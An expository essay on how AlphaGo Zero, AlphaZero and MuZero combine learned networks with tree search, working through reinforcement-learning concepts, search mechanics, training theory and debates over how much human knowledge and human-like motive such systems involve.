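# Competence without human-like goals in learned planning systems

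## The question and the terms needed to state it

A learned planning system is a computer program that chooses each action by working out what might follow from it, and that learns through training how to judge those possible futures. The best-known examples play board games. In October 2017 DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board than the other. AlphaGo Zero trained without any human games. It began with random moves, practised only against itself, and became stronger than any human player.

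AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in 2017, was the second of four related programs. The first, AlphaGo, appeared in 2016 and learned partly from records of human games. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), in a preprint in December 2017 and in *Science* a year later. MuZero, which has to learn its own substitute for the rules, came out as a preprint in 2019 and in *Nature* in 2020.

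People who become strong at Go usually have teachers, study old games, and keep at it for years for personal reasons, such as loving the game, wanting a title, or hating to lose. AlphaGo Zero had none of these. According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), each practice game ended with a score of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, and a training procedure used those scores to adjust the program. This process doesn't seem to involve wanting to win, at least in the way a person wants to.

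Can a program reach this sort of competence without human knowledge? Does it need human-like motives? Is success at games a reason to expect success at other tasks?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The original AlphaGo learned from human games, but nobody supposes that it acquired professional pride. A program trained without human examples might still develop something like a motive, even if nobody put one there. "Human knowledge" covers examples of human play, hand-written features and strategies, and the rules of the task. AlphaGo Zero did without the examples and the strategies, but it had the rules. Go also has complete rules and an undisputed score, and a program can practice it freely. Most jobs lack these advantages. Silver and colleagues write that their approach is "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one side's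 gain is the other's loss and both sides can see everything.

### Reinforcement learning on a three-by-three board

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trying actions and getting numbers back. Nobody labels the correct action for it. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show all the parts. Suppose the program plays X, it is X's turn, and the board looks like this, with numbers marking the three empty squares:

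| X | X | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| O | O | 6 |
| X | O | 9 |

X can win immediately on 3. O threatens to win on 6. Square 9 completes a line for nobody.

The *state* is this arrangement of marks together with whose turn it is. The *actions* are the legal moves, here 3, 6 and 9. The *reward* is a number that arrives after each action: say +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won, and 0 otherwise, draws included. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now until the end. Researchers often *discount* it, which means that they multiply a reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every turn of delay:

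G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, winning immediately on 3 gives a return of 1, while blocking on 6 and then winning on 3 a turn later gives 0.9. With γ = 1, the two are equally good. AlphaGo Zero's training uses no discount. It labels every position in a game with the final result, however many moves away that result was. The margin of victory doesn't affect the label either. In one of the practice games that Silver and colleagues reproduce, White won by half a point, which earns the same +1 as a win by a large margin.

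A *policy*, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A player who moves at random on the board above has a policy of one third for each square. The *value* of a state is the return to expect from there onward if play follows a given policy:

v(s) = E[G | s, π]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The position above is simple enough to work out by hand. Let both players move at random, with no discount:

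- X takes 3 and wins. That is worth +1.
- X takes 6. Half the time O replies on 3 and the game ends in a draw; half the time O replies on 9 and X wins on 3. The average is +0.5.
- X takes 9. Half the time O wins on 6, and half the time O takes 3 and the game ends in a draw. The average is −0.5.

The value of the position is the average of the three, which is 1/3. Now let X take a winning square whenever one is open, and the value of the very same position goes up to 1. The moves change in worth too: against an O who never misses a chance, 6 is worth 0 and 9 is worth −1. A value is therefore a prediction about particular players, and it goes out of date when the players improve. (The numbers for single moves go by the name of *action values*, with the letter Q. The notation is standard; Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an open textbook, uses the same letters.)

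A program can get at these values without doing the sum. It keeps a table with a guess for each state, plays many games, and after each one moves the guess a little towards the return that actually came:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(G − V(s))

Here α is the step size. If the guess starts at 0 and α is 0.1, one win from this position moves it to 0.1 and a second win to 0.19. Over many random games it eventually fluctuates around 1/3. The program can then shift its policy towards the moves that have done best, estimate the values again under the new policy, and repeat. Researchers call this *policy iteration*, and Silver and colleagues describe the training of AlphaGo Zero as an approximate version of it. A program that always makes the move with the highest current estimate may never find a better one, so it has to try other moves some of the time, which researchers call *exploration*.

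A table is enough for noughts and crosses because there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the grid with X, O and blanks. The same count for a Go board is 3³⁶¹, around 10¹⁷², and no program will ever visit more than a tiny fraction of those positions. Go programs therefore replace the table with a neural network, a mathematical function that uses a very large number of adjustable weights to turn a board position into estimates. Similar boards tend to give similar estimates, so practice on some positions improves the estimates for positions that never came up.

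The remaining distinction is between *model-based* and *model-free* learning. A *model* is whatever a program uses to predict what follows an action. In noughts and crosses, the rules are enough. A program can use them to reason forward from the board above: if X goes to 9, O can go to 6, and X loses. This is *planning*, choosing an action by first working out the consequences of possible actions. A model-free program does not work out consequences. It has a stored number for each move in this position, learned from past games, and plays the move with the largest number. Both programs pick square 3, so an observer could not tell them apart from that move alone.

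The distinction between model-based and model-free systems is less sharp than the names suggest. A program might have a model of only half the game, using the rules to find the position each of its own moves leads to and looking up the values of those positions, but with no way to predict the opponent's reply. AlphaGo Zero is fully model-based because it can use the rules to follow both sides' moves as far ahead as time allows. MuZero is also model-based, but it learns its model.

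### The Elo scale

Chess and Go players compare strength by Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, and so do the people who build game programs. Only the difference between two ratings means anything. In the usual formula, a player who stands d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A gap of zero gives 50%. A gap of 200 points gives about 76%, which Silver and colleagues round to a 75% chance of winning; 400 points gives 91%, and 600 gives 97%. Equal steps on the scale thus mean less and less in games won, and at the top a large improvement can be hard to see in a short match.

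Such ratings have three limitations. First, a rating belongs to a program under particular conditions. Silver and colleagues allowed AlphaGo Zero 0.4 seconds of thinking per move when they tracked its progress during training and 5 seconds in their final tournament, and a program that searches usually plays better with more time. Second, a rating depends on the pool of opponents. AlphaGo Zero was rated against other programs, so the evidence that it is superhuman is indirect and relies on its results against earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the best professionals. Third, a single number per player cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A program rated far above every human could still play badly against the style of a particular opponent, even a weak one.

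### Competence, goal and motive

*Competence* is reliable success at a stated task over a stated range of conditions, whatever produces it. A program that plays noughts and crosses by looking up each position in a complete table is fully competent at the game. *Superhuman* competence means being stronger than the best human players under the stated match conditions. A superhuman system can still have weaknesses.

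A *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour keeps steering towards when circumstances change, so we can look for one by changing the circumstances. Suppose a program plays 3 on the board above. If we rearrange the marks so that the winning square is 6, a program with the goal of winning plays 6, while one that only has a habit of playing in the top right corner does not. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought about attributing goals in a similar way. *Habits*, an article on personhood, describes his method as treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. His examples include dogs and chess-playing computers.

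A *motive* is a psychological state, such as curiosity, pride or fear, that moves a person to act. Two people can share the goal of winning a game while one plays for the prize money and the other to impress her father. The motive explains why a person pursues the goal, and often also when they stop.

By these definitions AlphaGo Zero may well have the goal of winning, which human players share. But it seems to lack the other concerns that a person brings to a game. A person may go easy on a child, stop when tired, or prefer a beautiful move to a safe one, and AlphaGo Zero's reward has no term for any of these. "Without human-like goals" here describes a program that steers towards an outcome with no human motive behind it and few of the other aims that would compete with it in a person. The reward is a number that the designer or the environment returns, and it is distinct from a goal.

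### Competence without comprehension

The better-known phrase "competence without comprehension" sounds similar to "competence without human-like goals" but makes a different claim. Dennett used it in *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012), an essay for *The Atlantic*, to name what Darwin and the mathematician Alan Turing had each discovered. His earlier paper, *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), starts with Robert MacKenzie, a hostile critic who complained in 1868 that on Darwin's theory one need not know how to make a perfect and beautiful machine in order to make it. Dennett thought that MacKenzie had described the theory correctly and was wrong only to be outraged. He then found the same inversion in Turing's work. Before Turing, "computers" were people, many of them women with mathematics degrees, who knew what arithmetic was. Turing showed that a machine could do the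 same calculations by following simple steps, without understanding arithmetic.

His examples come from biology as much as from computing. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the host bird's eggs out of the nest. The chick gets more food as a result, which is the reason for the behaviour, but it doesn't need to know that.

Dennett did not think the phrase "competence without comprehension" settled much about advanced machines. In the 2009 paper he allows that people may insist on describing capable devices this way, but adds that as the devices become more competent, denying that they have any comprehension at all "sounds less and less persuasive". He thought comprehension came in degrees and was built from parts that have none.

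Comprehension means grasping reasons, such as why a move works or what a rule is for. Goals are what behaviour steers towards, and motives are what drives it. Comprehension can be present without goals or motives, and vice versa. A retired grandmaster may understand a position completely without caring who wins, while the cuckoo chick is presumably hungry but understands nothing. When Silver and colleagues credit AlphaGo Zero with "a sophisticated understanding of Go concepts", they are therefore making a claim about comprehension, which Dennett's sliding scale leaves room for. A reader could accept that claim and still hold that the program has no motive for playing, or reject it and still grant that the program steers towards winning.

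## Planning by search guided by a learned network

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero choose moves by combining a neural network with a search. The network evaluates a position quickly but unreliably. The search is slower, but it corrects many of the network's mistakes by simulating moves and replies before the program plays.

The network takes a position s and returns a pair (p, v), where p is a list of probabilities, one for every move. Go has 362 moves, one for each of the 361 points of the board and one for passing. The value v is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used separate networks for p and v, and they also judged positions by playing them out to the end with fast, crude moves. AlphaGo Zero has a single network and judges positions by v alone.

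The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a planning method that grows a tree of possible futures and spends most effort on the promising branches. ("Monte Carlo" refers to random playouts, which AlphaGo Zero dropped.) The current position is the root of the tree, and each branch is a move. For every move in the tree, the program stores the probability P that the network gave it (the *prior*), its number of visits N, and the average value Q of those visits.

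One pass through the tree, called a *simulation*, goes like this:

1. *Select.* Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest score, then the reply with the highest score, and so on until it reaches a position that it has not evaluated before.
2. *Expand.* It adds the legal moves of this new position to the tree, each with N = 0.
3. *Evaluate.* One run of the network supplies the priors for those moves and a value v for the position.
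4. *Back up.* The program goes back along the path to the root, adds 1 to the N of every move on it, and includes v in each Q. The sign of v flips at every step, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

The score in the first step is

score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where "total visits" counts the visits to all the moves available in that position, and c is a constant. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as a move collects visits and grows slowly while the search is busy elsewhere.

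After a fixed number of simulations (1,600 per move when AlphaGo Zero trained, 800 for AlphaZero) the program turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

π(a) ∝ N(a)^(1/τ)

With the "temperature" τ at 1, a move with twice the visits is twice as likely to be played. With τ near 0, the program almost always plays the most visited move. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, to get some variety, and a value near 0 after that. It chose moves by visits rather than Q because a high Q may rest on one evaluation that was too high, while a move gets many visits only if its Q stays high. After each move, it kept the part of the tree below that move and discarded the rest.

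Traditional chess programs use *minimax*, which finds the line in which both sides play the best moves found and carries its value up to the root. AlphaZero instead averages all the evaluations below a move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argue in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that averaging suits a neural network, since minimax brings the largest errors up to the root while averaging lets errors cancel. This is plausible if the errors are fairly independent, but averaging won't help if the network misjudges a whole family of similar positions in the same direction. In any case, AlphaZero needed far fewer evaluations than Stockfish, a leading program that uses minimax. It evaluated about 80 thousand chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. Its strength also rose faster than Stockfish's when both had more time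 per move.

### Three moves and eight simulations

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For simplicity, assume that every simulation through A returns 0.1, every one through B returns 0.5, and every one through C returns −0.2. (In a real search, these values would change as the tree got deeper.) Let c be 1.5, let Q be 0 for any untried move, and break the first tie in favour of the highest prior.

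| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Visits to A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.21 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.26 | B | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | B | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.34 | A | 3, 3, 0 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.37 | B | 3, 4, 0 |
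| 8 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.40 | B | 3, 5, 0 |

By the sixth row there have been five visits, and √5 is about 2.24. A scores 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 2.24 / 3 = 0.77, and B scores 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.3 × 2.24 / 4 = 0.75. A gets another visit despite its much lower average, because B has just had three visits in a row, which shrank its bonus.

The network rated A twice as likely as B. After eight simulations, B has five visits, A has three and C has none, so the search has reversed the network's ranking of A and B. C's bonus keeps growing, though, and C would get its first visit in the 21st simulation if the search continued.

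### From visit counts to training target

With τ = 1, the visits 3, 5 and 0 become the probabilities π = (0.375, 0.625, 0). The program plays a move drawn from π and stores the position together with π. When the game is over, it adds the result z, again +1 or −1 (AlphaZero also has 0 for a draw), from the point of view of the player who was to move. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

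l = (z − v)² − π·log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. Suppose v was 0.2 in the example. If the player goes on to win, the squared error is 0.8² = 0.64, and if the player loses, it is 1.2² = 1.44. For a position from which the program wins 60% of its games and loses the rest, the average squared error is smallest when v is 0.2.

The second term compares the network's probabilities with those of the search. Here it is −(0.375 log 0.6 + 0.625 log 0.3), which is about 0.94. Its minimum is 0.66, when p equals π. The network computes a raw score for each move and then converts the scores into probabilities. This term pushes each raw score in proportion to π − p, which is −0.225 for A, +0.325 for B and −0.1 for C. The next time this position or one like it comes up, the network will give B a higher prior, and the search will start from that prior.

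The last term, with a small constant k, is a *regularisation* term. It discourages very large weights, which tend to occur when a network memorises the training games.

AlphaGo Zero's training repeated this on a large scale. The best network so far played batches of 25,000 games against itself, while a second process trained a new network on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the old one and replaced it in generating games if it won more than 55% of them. The first full run produced 4.9 million games in about three days. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually, always using the latest version to generate games.

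Both programs also mixed random noise into the priors at the root to encourage exploration. In AlphaGo Zero, the noise had a weight of one quarter.

### Why the loop improves play

A program that trains on its own output can still learn, because the search and the final result of the game add new information from the rules.

A position a few moves ahead is often easier to judge than the present one, because a capture has happened or a threat has failed. The search uses the rules to reach such positions, evaluates them, and brings the values back to the root. Its probabilities π are therefore usually better than the network's p, and training the network to imitate π gives it some of this benefit without any search. The next search starts from the better network and can go further.

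The final result keeps the values honest. The network's v is only a prediction, but z is what the rules say about a finished game, and it reflects the play of the program with its search. If the network is too optimistic about some kind of position, the program will head for such positions, lose, and train on the losses. (This only works for positions that come up in self-play.)

Silver and colleagues describe the search as "a powerful policy improvement operator" and self-play with search as a way to evaluate a policy. Improvement and evaluation are the two halves of policy iteration, as in the noughts and crosses example.

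At the start of training, the network's outputs are noise, so the search has almost nothing to guide it. Only the results of finished games carry information. Presumably the network first learns to judge positions a few moves from the end, and the search then spreads those judgements back to earlier and earlier positions.

### What theory guarantees

The oldest guarantee concerns the search by itself. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, a selection rule with a similar bonus for rarely visited moves but no prior. The standard result is that a UCT search converges on the best move, given a correct model of the game and unlimited simulations. A neglected move's bonus grows without limit, so the search eventually tries every branch, and in a finite game the tree eventually reaches final positions, which the rules score correctly. As visits concentrate on the best moves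 and replies, the averages approach the values under perfect play. This guarantee is of little use in Go, because a search of 1,600 simulations is far too short for it to apply.

It is more useful to ask whether a short search gives a better policy than the network it started from. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition of improvement, under which the new policy must be at least as good as the old one from every state and better from at least one, unless the old policy was already optimal. A standard way to meet this definition is to shift probability towards moves with higher action values. In the worked example, the network's own probabilities give an average value of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.19, and the search's probabilities give 0.35. If the action values are exactly right for the current policy, raising the average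 in this way guarantees an improvement.

AlphaZero's action values come from a network that is still learning, so they are never exactly right and the guarantee does not hold. The best update under such errors remains an open design question. Oren and colleagues propose giving each move's estimated advantage less weight the more uncertain the estimate is. This improved the aggregate results of a later AlphaZero variant in chess and 9 × 9 Go, but the method assumes that the errors are unbiased, which a learned network does not ensure.

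Even with correct values, a search that stops early can make the policy worse. After two simulations in the table, both visits have gone to A, so the search probabilities are 1, 0 and 0. These give an average value of 0.1, compared with 0.19 for the network alone, so training on them would make the network worse.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explain what the visit counts are approximating. Their starting point is a problem that has nothing to do with trees. Given the action values Q and the priors P, choose the probabilities y that maximise

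Σ Q(a)·y(a) − λ·KL(P, y)

The sum is the average value of the policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y departs from the network's priors, so the second term penalizes that departure. The weight λ is c√n / (m + n), where n is the number of simulations so far and m is the number of moves. It falls roughly as 1/√n, so the solution starts close to the priors and follows the action values more closely as the number of simulations grows.

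Grill and colleagues show that AlphaZero's hand-designed selection rule always picks the move where one more visit would raise this objective fastest, so the visit counts track the solution. In the worked example, after eight simulations, the exact solution is (0.382, 0.563, 0.055). The visit shares are (0.364, 0.545, 0.091) if one adds a visit to every move, as Grill and colleagues do to avoid dividing by zero. At 800 simulations, the exact solution would give B about 92%.

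They also derive a bound for a search with m moves and n simulations, in which no move's share can differ from the exact solution by more than (m − 1)/(m + n). The bound assumes that the solution stays fixed during the search, but in a real search it shifts as Q and λ change. The bound is also loose. For 362 moves and 1,600 simulations it is 0.18, the same as for three moves and eight simulations.

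Small searches are a problem in this analysis because visit counts are coarse and slow to change. Eight visits, for example, can only express probabilities in steps of one eighth, and a very good move that the search has just discovered needs many more visits before the counts reflect it. Grill and colleagues therefore replaced the visit counts with the exact solution in a scaled-down version of MuZero. On the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions, the modified program did far better than the original when both had 5 simulations per move. With about 24 or more, the two performed similarly. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using the exact solution as the training target, which fits the explanation.

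### A guarantee with few simulations

The exact solution still depends on which moves the search has visited. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this matters. The network assigns three moves prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true values are 0, 0 and 1. The network alone scores 0.2 on average, because it plays the third move a fifth of the time. With two simulations, a search that tries the two most probable moves and picks the better one always scores 0.

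Their remedy is to select the candidates at random, in a particular way. The program draws a random number g for every move from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the move's prior. The move with the highest total is then a fair draw from the network's policy, as if the program had simply sampled a move. The program takes the n moves with the highest totals, evaluates them, and plays the one with the highest

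g + log P + σ(Q)

where σ is any increasing function and g is the same random number as before.

On average, the program does at least as well as the network alone. To prove this, let X be the fair draw and Y the move finally played. If they differ, Y had a lower total than X before the values were added, so it can only have overtaken X by having a higher Q. Y is therefore always either the same move as X or a better one. In the example, the third move is among the two candidates about 49% of the time, so if σ gives the values enough weight, the average score rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

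The guarantee still needs correct action values. When these are noisy, the program has to visit the candidate moves repeatedly. Danihelka and colleagues do this by elimination. With 200 simulations, for example, the search might start with 16 moves and drop the lower-scoring half of those remaining after each of four rounds. They also change the training target by assigning any unvisited move the average value of the network's policy, so that it keeps a reasonable probability. In the worked example, C would no longer have a target of zero just because the search had not visited it.

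The resulting programs, Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, matched the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari games, and did much better than their predecessors when limited to few simulations. Danihelka and colleagues tested searches with as few as two. They say the original AlphaZero works well with many simulations, so the flaw they fixed was probably not serious under the conditions that made AlphaZero famous.

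None of these theorems covers the whole loop, in which a neural network with millions of weights learns from games that it helped to produce. Nobody has proved that this method must work, but training has been stable in practice. Earlier work had suggested that self-play might cycle without improving, or that the network might lose old skills as it acquired new ones. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly and had neither problem. AlphaZero then trained successfully in three games without the contest between old and new networks, which suggests that the contest was not what had kept training stable. These results are good evidence that the method works for these games.

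### How much the search adds

Silver and colleagues measured how much search contributed during play by entering AlphaGo Zero's network without search in their final tournament. It played the move with the highest probability and was rated 3,055 Elo. The same network with search, at 5 seconds per move, was rated 5,185.

By the usual rating formula, a gap of 2,130 points means an expected score of about one win in 200,000 games. Nobody has played that many, so the figure means only that the bare network would almost never win. The network was still rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used its own search and 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

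The first 3,055 points can't be credited to learning alone, because the network could not have reached that rating by this method without search, which played the training games and computed the targets it learned from. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick et al., 2021) tested these uses of planning separately in MuZero, across tasks that included Atari games, simulated robot control and Go on a 9 × 9 board. It found that planning was most useful during training, for computing the targets and generating the data. In full-size Go, going by AlphaGo Zero's two ratings, planning also helps a great deal during play.

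## What learning without human knowledge removes and what it keeps

DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero mastered Go "without human knowledge" needs some qualification, because people supplied the rules, a way of scoring games, a network suited to a square grid, and the whole procedure for searching and training. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that went into the program. They sensibly count anything that somebody would have to replace before the program could learn a different game.

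The table extends their list to ten kinds of human input and all four programs. "AlphaGo" here means the versions that beat Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol in 2016. The MuZero column is based on the comparison with AlphaZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019).

| Human input | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
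|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example games | Yes, at the start of training | No | No | No |
| Hand-made features | Yes | No | No | No |
| Strategy heuristics | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rules inside the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a learned model instead |
| Legal moves at the current position | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | Game result | Game result | Game result, with draws | Game result, or points in Atari |
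| Board encoding | Grid, plus the features above | Grid of stones | Grid of pieces, plus counters for special rules | Much as AlphaZero; screen images in Atari |
| Rotations and reflections of the board | Yes | Yes | No | None reported |
| Network design | Two convolutional networks | One residual network | One residual network | Three linked networks |
| Learning rule | Human-designed | Human-designed | Human-designed | Human-designed |

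A hand-made feature is a quantity that a person thought worth calculating from the position, such as Stockfish's measures of king safety and pawn structure in chess. A strategy heuristic is advice written as code. In Go, for example, filling in your own "eyes" (the empty points that keep a group of stones alive) is nearly always a mistake, and all earlier Go programs had a rule against it. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule and had to learn to avoid the mistake.

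Somebody had to work out the reward, though it may look like the simplest item in the table. Under the scoring rules that people use, a Go game has no well-defined score if it stops before the players have settled their boundaries, and random players will often stop too early. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with the Tromp–Taylor rules, which can score any final position, and used Chinese rules for its matches.

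The board encoding also contains some knowledge of the rules. AlphaGo Zero's network receives the last eight positions because Go forbids certain repetitions, which can't be identified from the current stones alone. For chess, AlphaZero's network also receives the castling rights, the number of times the position has occurred, and the number of moves without progress. MuZero's search doesn't use the rules, but its designers lengthened the chess input from 8 positions to 100 so that it could predict draws correctly. They presumably chose 100 because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Designers who knew this rule decided how much history the network would receive, even though they didn't give MuZero the rule itself.

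Some choices of this kind make little difference. AlphaZero's network represents a chess move by the square a piece leaves and how it moves from there, which gives 4,672 possibilities. Silver and colleagues also tried a plain list of moves, and the final result was almost identical, although training was slightly slower. AlphaZero did not use rotations and reflections of the board even in Go, where they are valid and had given AlphaGo Zero eight versions of every training position.

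MuZero differs from AlphaZero mainly in the fourth row. AlphaZero's search used the rules to find the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero's learned model replaces the rules in all three uses, and the program receives a list of legal moves only for the position actually on the board.

### AlphaGo Zero's two training runs

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first training run, which lasted three days. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was already stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours DeepMind played the two programs against each other under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol match in Seoul, with two hours for each player followed by three extra periods of 60 seconds. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games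 to 0. It ran on four TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

The second run used a network twice as deep and took about 40 days and 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Their ratings in DeepMind's internal tournament were 327 points apart, which predicts about 87 wins in 100, close to the actual result.

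The match against AlphaGo Master is better evidence about the effect of human knowledge than the 100–0 result. Master used the same network design, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made features and fast playouts. None of these was necessary to reach AlphaGo Zero's higher level, and they may have held Master back, though the match can't show which of them did.

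AlphaGo Lee was held back considerably by its older network design. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the design by training four networks on the same 2 million self-play games and giving each the same search. Using a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to what it receives, added over 600 Elo points compared with the older type. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added around another 600. By the Elo formula, a lead of 1,200 points means an expected score of 99.9%. Better engineering by people could therefore explain much of AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee, so the result is weak evidence on whether training on self-play works better than training on human games.

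### The same network trained on human games

To compare self-play fairly with learning from human games, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design as the one in the three-day run. It trained for three days on amateur games from KGS, an online Go server, learning to predict the move the human player chose in each position. The resulting player was better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train and ended up much stronger.

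The human-trained network was still better at guessing what people would do. On a separate set of professional games it predicted 54.3% of the moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-trained network. But the self-trained network was better at predicting who would win those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (Always predicting an even game would give 0.25. In the text of their accepted manuscript, Silver and colleagues claim that the human-trained network was better at this too, which contradicts the figures in their own table.)

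The training targets probably explain most of the difference in strength. A game record gives one move per position, and that move may be a mistake. A network trained to predict these moves also learns the mistakes, at least the common ones. AlphaGo Zero's targets came from its own search and improved as the network did.

This comparison with pure imitation of amateurs leaves open whether human games are useful as a starting point. They don't prevent superhuman play, since AlphaGo Master began with human data and reached it. More self-play also did not move the self-taught program steadily further from human moves. The network from its 40-day run predicted 51.3% of the professionals' moves, slightly more than its weaker predecessor, though it was also larger.

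### Chess, shogi and the argument about Stockfish

AlphaZero used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, except for the amount of exploration noise, which Silver and colleagues scaled to the typical number of legal moves. They trained a separate network for each game. In chess, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish after four hours, and in shogi it overtook Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, in less than two hours. If AlphaGo Zero's settings had contained hidden advice about Go, they should have worked badly in these other games.

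These times are less surprising given that 5,000 TPUs were playing the practice games. Four hours on 5,000 chips equals more than two years of computing on one. The full chess run took nine hours and 44 million games.

AlphaZero then played 100 games against each opponent, with one minute per move. It won 28 games against Stockfish, 25 of them as White, drew 72 and lost none. It beat Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

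Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the Stockfish match. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, told Chess.com in December 2017 that the settings were strange. Stockfish can spend more time on critical moves, but this ability is useless when every move gets exactly one minute. The version was a year old, and it ran on 64 threads, far more than its developers had properly tested. It had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, too little for so many threads. Other critics pointed out that Stockfish had no opening book, the prepared library of first moves that such programs normally use.

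DeepMind had partly answered the complaint about openings. AlphaZero and Stockfish had also played 100 games from each of the 12 most popular human openings, and AlphaZero had won more games than it lost from every one. The version of the paper published in *Science* in December 2018 addressed the other complaints. It reports a 1,000-game match with three hours per player and 15 extra seconds per move, in which Stockfish had 44 processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with an opening book.

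The first match implies a lead of about 100 Elo points, and the longer one a lead of about 52. The critics were therefore probably right that the first match exaggerated the difference, although strong programs also draw more often when they have more time. The hardware remained a problem, since there is no agreed way to convert four TPUs into ordinary processor cores. But whatever the exact margin, AlphaZero played at least as well as Stockfish without any of the features that made up Stockfish's evaluation, which human experts had chosen and tuned over many years.

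### Was the slate blank?

DeepMind's papers describe both programs as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this is misleading. He treats the abilities of any mind or machine as the product of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A truly blank slate would have no built-in representations or knowledge, and only a minimal algorithm, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

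AlphaGo Zero still depended on a lot of human knowledge. Its programmers built in the tree search, the rules, the board and the symmetries. They also chose convolutional layers, which recognise the same local pattern wherever it occurs on the board. Marcus adds that the programmers knew a great deal about Go, since the paper's 17 authors included the professional player Fan Hui and ten people who had worked on the original AlphaGo.

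Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with a program DeepMind published in 2015, which learned to play Atari games from the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. The Atari program was much closer to a blank slate, because it had no built-in rules, game-specific representation, tree search or extra training data made from symmetries. If it can't learn to play Go at the highest level, then AlphaGo Zero's strength must come partly from what people built into it.

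He suspects that DeepMind had tried the Atari program on Go and kept quiet about the failure. He gives no evidence for this, but his argument depends only on the assumption that such a program would fall well short. Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind later made a similar point, writing that model-free methods, the kind the Atari program used, are far from the best results in chess and Go.

But none of this machinery specifies how to play well. AlphaGo Zero had all of it at the start of training, when it played random moves. Three days later only the weights had changed, and the program was superhuman. The information about good moves in those weights must have come from its own games. The search was not a hidden source of expertise, because earlier programs with tree search and plenty of hand-made Go knowledge had reached only a strong amateur level.

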